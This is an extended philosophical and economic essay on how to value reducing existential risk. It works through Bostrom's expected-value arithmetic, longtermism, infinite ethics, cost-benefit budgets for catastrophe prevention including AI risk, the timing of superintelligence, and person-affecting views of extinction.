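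The second estimate has biological humans settling as much of the universe as they can reach, and comes to 10³⁴ years of life. Bostrom assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years, which implies about 10¹⁹ stars within reach. In the third estimate those stars power computers instead. If each runs 10²⁵ minds for 5 billion years, the total is about 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives. (Bostrom also expresses this as 10⁷¹ computer operations. On his own inputs it should be about 10⁷⁸, because 10⁷¹ allows only one second of computing for each year of life.)

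Bostrom then multiplies. A cut in risk of one millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. On the Earth-only estimate its expected value is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

That is 100 million lives, from a change in the odds far too small for anyone to observe.

Bostrom estimates how many people *could* live on Earth, then treats that number, without justification, as what humanity would lose on average in a catastrophe. He can defend the figure by including the larger scenarios, since even a 10⁻³⁶ chance of 10⁵² lives adds another 10¹⁶ to the expected total. But readers who prefer the Earth-only figure because it avoids speculation about space and computers can't rely on those scenarios. They have to multiply 10¹⁶ by the chance that humanity lasts a billion years. If that chance is one in a thousand, the same cut in risk is worth 100,000 lives, which is still a great deal.

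The second sum uses the computer scenario but gives it only a 1% chance of being right. The cut in risk is now one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

In the paper, Bostrom instead writes that the cut is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰. This understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. The error is in the journal version, and Khatchadourian (2015) repeats it in *The Doomsday Invention*, his New Yorker profile of Bostrom.

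Correcting the error only strengthens Bostrom's conclusion. Still, it is a little worrying that a factor larger than the world's population can be left out without making the answer look wrong. Nobody can tell intuitively whether 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ lives is the more sensible result, so readers can check the argument only by checking its inputs.

Bostrom suggests from these sums that one might consider even the tiniest reduction in existential risk more valuable than saving a billion lives for certain. Only the computer scenario supports such a sweeping claim. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, reducing the risk by 10⁻⁴¹ is worth as much as saving a billion lives. On the Earth-only estimate, the reduction has to be at least 10⁻⁷, and the 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's first example is worth only 100 million lives. So someone who accepts only this more cautious estimate should still take existential risk very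 seriously, but should sometimes choose to save the billion people instead.

Bostrom also claims that saving a billion people would slightly change the total existential risk, and that this side effect almost certainly matters more than the lives saved. He doesn't say whether the risk would rise or fall. If he is right, a utilitarian can't tell whether saving a billion people is good overall without first knowing how it affects that risk.

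### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom had already turned this line of thought into his maxipok rule in 2002. The name is short for maximizing the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb for setting priorities, not an absolute principle, because morality has other aims besides preventing catastrophe. Existential risks aren't making anyone suffer now, so working on them feels less rewarding than other good works, and Bostrom worried that donors would drift towards projects that feel good and achieve less. By 2013 he had limited the rule to actions taken out of impersonal concern for humankind, which excludes matters such as how parents treat their children.

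Bostrom describes maxipok as a kind of satisficing rule: it aims for an outcome that is good enough and doesn't rank the outcomes above that line. It is simpler than maximizing expected value but can favor a different policy. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of a future worth 100 units, and another gives an 89% chance of a future worth 110. If catastrophe is worth nothing, the second policy has the higher expected value (97.9 versus 90), but maxipok favors the first. The rule works well as a shortcut if all acceptable futures are about equally good, or if people have little influence over which one occurs. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects maxipok, arguing that people can improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing catastrophe.

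The name "maxipok" also invites confusion with maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin gives absurd advice about existential risk, although it sounds like the natural rule for someone who fears catastrophe. Some existential risk will remain whatever anyone does. Bostrom's example is a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could arrive at any moment. Suppose a city must choose between a telescope that looks for asteroids and a summer festival. The worst case for both is that everyone dies next week, so maximin favors the festival, which people would at least have enjoyed. The telescope's advantage is that it makes the worst case less likely, but maximin does not take probability into account.

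### Why the numbers have to be finite

According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom argues that the consequences of extinction are "near-infinitely bad", so the smallest step towards preventing it is near-infinitely valuable. The phrase is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is misleading because no finite number is near infinity, and even 10⁵² is no closer to it than 7 is. The profile also compares Bostrom's interest in risk to an insurance agent's. That comparison fits him better, since an insurer can't set a premium without a finite estimate of the loss.

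If the loss from extinction is finite, risks can be compared with one another, which Schell's infinite stake made impossible. It also means that, for any given cut in risk, saving enough lives for certain would be worth more. Bostrom keeps his numbers finite by leaving out infinite values. He sets them aside in a 2003 footnote, and in a 2013 footnote he lists them among the unresolved difficulties of theories that add up value.

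Infinite values may be hard to leave out, because the universe may be infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) examine what would follow in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. The usual argument assumes that value adds up across people, that everyone counts equally wherever and whenever they live, and that a risky option is worth its expected value. Some leading theories in cosmology imply that space contains infinitely many people. If their lives are good, the total value is already infinite. It stays infinite whether we add 10⁵² good lives or kill everyone on Earth, so no act appears to be better than any other. The problem remains even if the universe is probably finite, because any chance of infinite value makes the expected value of every option infinite. If infinite suffering is also possible, the expected value is undefined.

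Nearly every proposal in this area accepts a natural repair, which is to subtract each person's welfare in one outcome from their welfare in the other and add up the differences, instead of comparing totals. Suppose that the first three people have welfare 0, 1 and 1 in outcome A and 1, 0 and 0 in outcome B, and that infinitely many other people have 1 each in both. Both totals are infinite, but the differences (A minus B) are −1, +1 and +1, followed by zeros forever. They add up to 1, so A is better. A similar method works for probabilities. If people can affect only a finite part of the universe, they can therefore reason as though the rest did not exist.

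Bostrom's largest estimate of the number of lives passes this test because the accelerating expansion of space limits how far anyone could ever travel. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that the finite argument mostly holds. They acknowledge that every theory of infinite value has some strange implications, and that physics doesn't quite rule out acts with infinite predictable effects. These problems remain unsolved, but they are no reason to return to treating extinction as an infinite loss.

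### A more general version

Bostrom's calculations start with a reduction in risk and leave out the cost of achieving it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that cost in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that, in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are those that are best for the far future (roughly, everything more than a century away), and that most of the good these options do occurs then.

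Their benchmark for doing good in the near term is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If humanity lasts a million years on Earth, as a mammal species might, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ more people. Their main estimate of the expected number of future people is higher, at 10²⁴, because small chances of a huge future account for most of the average. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way would on its own contribute 10³², while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

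For pandemics, they start from a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the next century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk. This lowers the probability of extinction by about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each $100. Multiplied by 10²⁴ people, that is about 200 million lives per $100. For artificial superintelligence, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes. The table gives their results, in lives or the equivalent per $100.

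| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future people | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the first two columns, every attempt to reduce existential risk beats bednets. In the last column, the asteroid survey also wins, but that money has been spent. Of the options still open, only work on AI comes out ahead. So anyone who won't count on people settling space or on conscious computers has to rely on the AI row, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports its figures. Its inputs could be 4,000 times too optimistic before bednets matched it. The row describes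 the situation in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on the problem was spending under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say this neglect is crucial to the argument, because the best opportunities tend to be funded first.

One objection is that the effects of most acts fade, or become impossible to predict, long before a century has passed. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world tend to last once reached. Extinction is the clearest case, because humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time. A world under the permanent control of one AI system, or of a dictator who hands power to one, might be another. If the world could soon enter either a good or a bad state of this kind, changing the odds between them has effects that don't fade.

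The second example makes Greaves and MacAskill's argument more general than Bostrom's. A civilisation under a badly designed AI might be as large as one that turned out well, so the choice affects the quality of future lives as well as their number. Someone who thinks extra happy people add no value can still prefer the better of two equally large futures. So can someone who expects the future to be bad on balance and wants it to be less bad. Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion also helps their case, because a cautious person has more reason to guard against disaster.

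In 2003 Bostrom thought that his conclusion could survive "some degree" of discounting future lives. It can if distant lives all count for, say, a tenth as much as present ones, but not if their weight shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, as it does in the discounting that economists normally use. At 1% a year, a life 100,000 years from now counts for less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of a life today, and no population in Bostrom's papers is big enough to make up for that. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest annual rate defeats the argument, but they reply that almost all moral philosophers, and a fair number of economists, reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later.

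They also argue that people *ought* to act on this, even if morality involves more than producing good results. In their view, people should choose one of the best options available when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. Giving to one charity instead of another usually meets those conditions, but they say that committing an atrocity for the sake of future generations does not.

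A critic might answer that a tiny benefit to each of a vast number of people can't add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. The Briton's contribution made almost no difference to any other individual, but the Briton arguably still had a duty to fight. This is a good reply, though they acknowledge that someone who chooses the far future over the near future may be passing up a chance to save many identified people, which the Briton wasn't.

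Even if the whole argument succeeds, it supports spending more than the world spends now, but doesn't establish how much would be enough. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that their thesis would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, similarly find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

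### The premises

Bostrom's conclusion that a tiny cut in extinction risk is worth more than almost any ordinary good deed depends on six premises.

1. **Future lives count fully.** A good life has the same value whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person will exist anyway. Without this premise, the 10¹⁶ people who might never be born add little or nothing to the loss.

2. **Those lives would be good on balance.** Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because people usually think present lives worth living, and a civilisation able to settle space could presumably provide at least tolerable conditions. If he is wrong, the same multiplication shows that preventing extinction does enormous harm.

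3. **Value adds up without limit.** Suppose instead that no future, however large, could be better than a trillion good lives. The 10⁻⁸ cut in risk would then be worth at most 10,000 lives, and the 10⁻²⁰ cut would be worth a hundred-millionth of one life.

4. **Surviving the present danger gives humanity a real chance of a very long future.** If another equally serious danger always follows, escaping this one gains much less than 10¹⁶ lives.

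5. **Expected value is the right guide at any probability, however small.** Many people who would accept a 1% chance of saving 500 lives over the certainty of saving 4 will hesitate at 10⁻²⁰, and Bostrom himself wrote a dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging", about how badly such reasoning can go wrong.

6. **People can tell which acts lower the risk.** A programme that is as likely to raise the risk by 10⁻⁸ as to lower it by 10⁻⁸ has no expected benefit, however many lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill consider people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They might have spread Christianity by force, without ever thinking of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless think it too pessimistic to say that work on AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems reasonable for safety research in general, but it is much harder to be confident about a particular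 project whose expected effect is one part in a hundred million.

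## The insurance argument that counts only people now alive

Bostrom's totals are so large because they include people who don't exist yet. A more modest argument is that, even counting only the about 8 billion people now alive, reducing the risk of extinction is worth a lot of money by the standards that governments already apply to road safety. A 10⁻⁸ cut in the risk of extinction in the near future would save 80 lives on average, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's Earth-only calculation. A cut of one percentage point would save 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

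People often explain this argument by comparing it to insurance. Few homeowners expect a fire this year, but most pay for cover, and humanity might likewise spend money to guard against a disaster that probably won't happen. The comparison is only partly accurate.

### Insurance that nobody can collect

A homeowner can deal with the risk of fire in three ways. Market insurance pays out after a fire. Sprinklers make a fire less destructive, which economists call self-insurance. Safer wiring makes a fire less likely, which they call self-protection. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) credit these distinctions to a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker and apply them to the security of whole countries.

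Only self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, applies to extinction. An insurance policy against extinction would be worthless because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Insurers also rely on many premiums to cover a few claims, and extinction would hit every policyholder at once. Limiting the damage helps in lesser catastrophes, for example by storing food for a nuclear winter, but extinction has no milder version. If a few thousand people survive in a bunker and later repopulate the Earth, the bunker has prevented extinction, so it counts as self-protection.

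The insurance comparison is more useful for explaining why a sensible buyer pays more than the expected loss. Suppose someone has wealth of 100 and a 1% chance of losing 90 of it, so the expected loss is 0.9. Suppose also that their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, which means that falling from 100 to 10 hurts as much as falling from 10 to 1. Their expected satisfaction is

0.99 × ln 100 + 0.01 × ln 10 ≈ 4.582,

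and a guaranteed wealth of about 97.7 would give them the same. They would therefore pay up to 2.3 to be rid of the risk, or two and a half times the expected loss.

That result holds for full insurance and for removing a small risk completely, but not for every cut in probability. If the loss of 90 were certain and a precaution could lower its chance to 99%, the expected gain would again be 0.9, but the same person would pay only about 0.23. This is because they would almost certainly still end up with 10, and would then badly miss whatever they had spent. Insurance would compensate them for the loss, but a precaution that fails leaves them even poorer.

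That worry doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to miss the money. But the logarithm doesn't help here either, because extinction isn't a loss of wealth. Cook and Graham point out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods with a market price and leaves out irreplaceable ones. Economists instead price a small change in the risk of death by looking at what people pay for it.

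### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death that together prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers infer such figures mostly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

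Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, on average, 330,000 of about 330 million Americans. At $14.2 million per life, that is worth about $4.7 trillion, or $14,200 per person. Applying the same price to all 8 billion people gives $114 trillion, about what the world produces in a year, but that overstates what people would pay, because most have far lower incomes than Americans.

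At the same price, a 10⁻⁸ cut in the risk is worth about $47 million to Americans, so a programme that achieved it for $1 billion would fail the test by a wide margin. On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, it would save lives for $10 each.

Multiplying in this way works only for small risks. By the same calculation, removing a 10% chance of death would be worth $1.4 million to each person, which is more than most people could ever pay. The method also prices only each person's wish not to die. It leaves out the deaths of their children and everyone else, and the loss of the "common world" that mattered to Schell.

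Official practice is also less settled than the phrase "standard cost-benefit analysis" suggests. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped its longstanding practice of putting a money value on the health benefits of air pollution limits (Feldscher, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, 2026). The agency's reason was that the money figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted (Mondaq, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, 2026). It is therefore unlikely to accept a money value for human extinction, which has never happened.

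### Can the expected loss be infinite?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may fail for catastrophes. People have too little experience of extreme warming to know how widely its effects might vary. Averaging over everything they can't rule out produces a probability distribution with a "fat tail", which means that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get more extreme. More data narrows the uncertainty but doesn't remove the fat tail.

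As a simplified example, suppose that the harm from a catastrophe is 10 if it leaves people with a tenth of their present consumption, 100 if it leaves them with a hundredth, 1,000 if a thousandth, and so on. The first outcome has a probability of one in a hundred. If each later outcome is a hundred times less likely than the one before, the outcomes add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on to the expected harm, for a total of about 0.11. If each is only ten times less likely, every outcome adds 0.1, and the total grows without limit.

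Weitzman called his version of this result the "dismal theorem". In Nordhaus's (2010) summary, society has, under limited conditions, an indefinitely large expected loss from unlikely disasters, so cost-benefit analysis can't be applied. This would raise the same problem as Schell's infinite stake.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but his *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) found that the theorem fails for a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

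For extinction, the critics have the stronger argument. The infinity in the example arises because harm has no upper limit as people get poorer, so extreme poverty eventually counts as far worse than death. If the most that anyone can lose is their life, valued at $14.2 million, then extinction costs Americans at most $4.7 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it costs them $4.7 billion. The basic idea still holds, because the rarest outcomes can account for most of the expected harm even with this limit. Weitzman found that in climate policy this can easily outweigh the effect of discounting the future.

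### What the United States should pay

The American judge Richard Posner had already used the value of a life to argue, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks, according to Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Shulman and Thornley cite Posner as a precedent and give a more detailed budget in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They ask what the US government should spend to prevent global catastrophes over ten years, and define these as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

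Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities for the next century from Ord, who gives 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though by their own figures it is closer to eight times.

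The measures they recommend include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that watches waste water for new pathogens, taking missiles off high alert and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that the whole package cuts the risk by at least 0.1 points. With at least five-ninths of the population dying in a catastrophe, this cut saves about 181,500 Americans on average. They then make cautious choices throughout. They value each life at $7 million, assume that the benefit comes only after ten years, and discount it by 7% a year:

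181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Value of the cut in risk | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| 0.1 points, $100,000 per healthy year of life, 7% | $412 billion | $1.03 |
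| 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% | $8 trillion | $20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate of what the package would achieve. On the assumptions in the first row, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points.

Shulman and Thornley's budget doesn't match the risks very well. Biological measures take more than nine-tenths of the itemised cost, and AI gets at most $10 billion, even though it accounts for over half of the risk they assume. On Ord's figures, eliminating engineered pandemics would lower the decade's risk by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reduction of 0.5 points, the other 0.2 would have to come from the small sums for AI and nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley regard the pandemic figure as too low, because it covers only existential catastrophes, but 0.5 points still looks optimistic.

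The pandemic measures can also be justified without estimating the risk of unprecedented disasters. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. Preventing a fifth of them would cut that chance to 0.8%, which would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic part of the package costs about $30 billion a year, so preventing that many would cover its cost, even without counting the protection against worse pandemics.

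Shulman and Thornley argue that nobody has acted on this case, despite its strength, because almost nobody has a personal interest in doing so. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but whoever works for one bears the burden of that work and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Countries have the same problem. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile if several countries shared the bill.

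### A much larger budget for AI

The economist Charles Jones asks how much Americans should spend to reduce the risk from AI if they care only about their own lives. He starts with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led people to limit their activity so much that they gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar effort might be reasonable, although Jones doesn't claim that the response to COVID-19 was the right size.

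In his model, a person divides income between consumption and safety, and should keep buying safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how many years of consumption the rest of a life is worth. Jones first tries low values. A 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth $10 million, or 180 years of consumption:

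0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million runs with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%, and in a third of the runs the best amount to spend is zero.

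These figures look far too high. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to mix units. It measures income in ten-year periods but values the rest of a life at 180 of those periods, when the evidence supports 180 years. If both are in years, the first dollar spent returns about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend in the main scenario is zero.

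The simpler calculation comes closer to the $40 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's budget. Once its units are corrected, the 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP to be spread over the decade, or about $50 billion a year.

The two analyses differ most in their estimates of how much spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main scenario, $400 billion would remove about 0.5% of the risk, while Shulman and Thornley assume their package removes over 5%. There is little evidence for either figure. Jones accepts that his conclusion is approximate, and Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he can't give the exact number.

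### When waiting costs lives too

Both budgets assume that safety requires only money. It may also take time, and people die while they wait. In 2003 Bostrom considered a utilitarian who counts only people who already exist or will exist regardless of what we do. If nobody alive at the time would benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He placed this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and called reducing existential risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Whether to work on it or on those other problems would depend on where a person could do the most good.

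Bostrom then changed one assumption. Technology might stop ageing within the lifetime of some people now alive, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Those people might then live for billions of years. That prospect makes extinction much worse for them, but it also makes it much worse to die of old age just before the cure arrives. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to balance reducing the risk of extinction against developing the technology quickly.

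Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance for AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day as things stand. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

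(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. The figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Discounting later years by 3% annually, Bostrom's medium rate, lowers the limit to 44%.

That sum also compares launching now with never launching. If safety research steadily lowers the danger, it is better to wait until another year of research would save fewer people than would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about nine years and a 19% chance that the launch kills everyone. If research halves the risk each year, the wait is about four years and the final risk is 3%. If research removes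 only 1% of the remaining risk a year, the best time to launch is immediately, with the risk still at 50%.

A total utilitarian would find the 19% unacceptable, because Bostrom's 2003 calculations justify a far longer delay to reduce existential risk by even one percentage point.

In his more detailed models, extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. For example, few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double the time they have left. He also assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is usually to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. The best date also differs between people, since the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and comfortable do. Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy, and he lists many ways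 an attempted pause could backfire.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the paper's online discussion that he wouldn't defend its moral standpoint as the correct one, all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more complicated view. That is a fair reply about ethics, but the result is just as useful to anyone who wants a reason to hurry. An earlier model, in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), suggests that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

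### A large budget, but a limited one

Shulman and Thornley regard the limits of their argument as an advantage. They say a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay scientists to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or to build sealed colonies where people train to restart civilisation. Voters would not accept these sacrifices. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it counts what citizens would be willing to pay.

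They also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme one. The most effective measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway, and each further measure has less risk left to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the risk is 1%. Halving either chance reduces the risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

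The arithmetic is right, but it won't reassure a longtermist, because on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, removing that last quarter of a percentage point of risk is worth 25 trillion lives in expectation. For someone who counts future people, two policies that leave similar levels of risk can therefore differ enormously in value.

The two arguments differ most over refuges, which would save hardly anyone now alive but might let humanity recover. Shulman and Thornley would have governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If each American would give $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year. But they object to valuing future lives at the government's usual price per life, because most citizens would reject the spending this would justify.

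Spending to reduce extinction risk is harder to justify for a private donor who counts all living people equally than for a government. On the cautious figures, Shulman and Thornley's package saves 5 million people worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. That is cheap by American standards, but 20 times the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill gave as the cost of saving a life with bednets. If $1 billion spent on AI safety prevents 1% of a 0.1% risk, as they assumed, it saves 80,000 living people at $12,500 each, still about three times the cost with bednets. If the risk is 1%, the cost falls to $1,250, which is less than with bednets. A programme that reduced the risk by only Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ would have to cost less than $320,000, because bednets could save 80 people for that amount.

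## Views on which people who are never born add nothing to the loss

Philosophers with person-affecting views hold that someone who never exists loses nothing by not existing. They would therefore leave future people out of Shulman and Thornley's budget on moral grounds, regardless of what voters were willing to pay for.

The view starts from a common intuition about having children. Suppose a couple could have a child who would very probably be happy, and they decide not to. Hardly anyone thinks they have wronged that child or need an excuse. But if they knew that any child they conceived would live for a few years in constant pain, nearly everyone would think they had a strong reason not to conceive. So a possible child's misery counts against creating it, but a possible child's happiness doesn't seem to count in favour. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry.

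Narveson favored making existing people happy but was neutral about creating new happy people. He explained the asymmetry by asking who could complain about the couple's choice. If they have the miserable child, that child suffers, but if they don't have the happy child, nobody exists to miss the happiness.

Johann Frick, a later defender, compares creating a person to making a promise. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make extra promises just to keep them. Keeping a promise is no better than never having made it, but breaking it is worse. Frick thinks that people likewise have reason to give a good life to anyone they create, but that this gives them no reason to create anyone. The comparison shows that the asymmetry is at least coherent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that a happy life, unlike a kept promise, is worth having for its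 own sake.

### What extinction takes from the living

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns assesses extinction using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a rule only because of how it would affect them or some other individual. She considers four reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain and early death, and traumatise people who knew it was coming. She accepts only the last two, because only they give some individual a complaint.

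On this account, how wrong extinction is depends on how it happens. A war that kills everyone would be a terrible wrong. Sterilising everyone, as Schell's substance would, is also wrong, because living people would lose the chance to have children and would face a bleak old age. But if everyone freely chose not to have children and was content with the result, humanity would end without anyone being wronged.

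Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualism itself does not rule out possible people having a claim to exist. They draw on Parfit, who held that coming into existence can be good for someone even if never existing would not have been bad for them. That view is reasonable for people who do exist, but it is harder to see how it gives a complaint to people who never will, and Finneron-Burns's argument requires only that such people have no complaint.

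Humanity will eventually die out, and James Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from a timeless and impersonal point of view, it is no better for this to happen later than earlier. People have reasons to want extinction to come later, but these reasons come from their own place in history, because they have children, and plans and traditions that they want others to carry on. Lenman thinks other considerations can override even this wish for successors, for instance if the successors would face serious harm.

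One objection to Lenman's argument is that it matters when a person dies, even though everyone dies eventually. But someone who dies at 20 instead of 80 misses 60 years they would have lived, whereas if humanity ends early, the people who would have lived later don't miss anything, at least if the procreation asymmetry is right. So Lenman's argument is consistent for those who accept the asymmetry, but it can't persuade anyone who rejects it.

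### Valuing survival without adding up lives

Many people who favor the asymmetry still feel that Finneron-Burns and Lenman have left something out, because even painless human extinction seems to them a terrible waste. Several philosophers have tried to explain that feeling without counting the happiness of people who are never born.

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), Robert Adams starts from how people care about their own lives. He treats a life as a project that someone shapes and takes responsibility for, so its value is more than a sum of good experiences. He extends this idea to humanity, whose future he sees as a vast project that people already share, made up of the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope of a more just society and parents' hopes for their grandchildren. He thinks it matters how the whole project goes, including how it connects with the past. In *Unfinished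 Business* (2023), Jonathan Knutzen develops a related suggestion by Jonathan Bennett that extinction any time soon would leave important business undone.

Samuel Scheffler tests how much living people depend on those who will come after them. Like Schell, he imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so early deaths can't explain why this would be bad. He still expects that people would find it profoundly depressing and that much of what they do would start to seem pointless. As The New York Review of Books describes his view, friendship and games would keep their value, but long projects such as looking for a cure for cancer would not.

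Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, gives four kinds of reasons to care about humanity's survival. The first is interest, because people's own activities depend on it. The second is love of humanity, which many people feel. The third is that they value things such as singing, jokes and acts of kindness, which would vanish with humanity. The fourth is reciprocity, because future people will depend on those alive now, who need successors to give their work a point.

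In a review of the book, Greaves doubts that this is an alternative to the utilitarian account. If people should protect humanity because it makes their own lives feel worthwhile, the reason is self-interested, and she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on that when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading and says that future people matter to us in their own right. Greaves answers that his claim either reports that we care or restates the utilitarian claim that future people matter.

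She is right that Scheffler doesn't give much of a reason to someone who feels no attachment to humanity. But the two accounts still differ in how concern grows with the number of people. If a future would have ten times as many equally happy people, a utilitarian has ten times as much reason to protect it, but someone who loves humanity, or needs successors to continue a line of research, does not have ten times as much.

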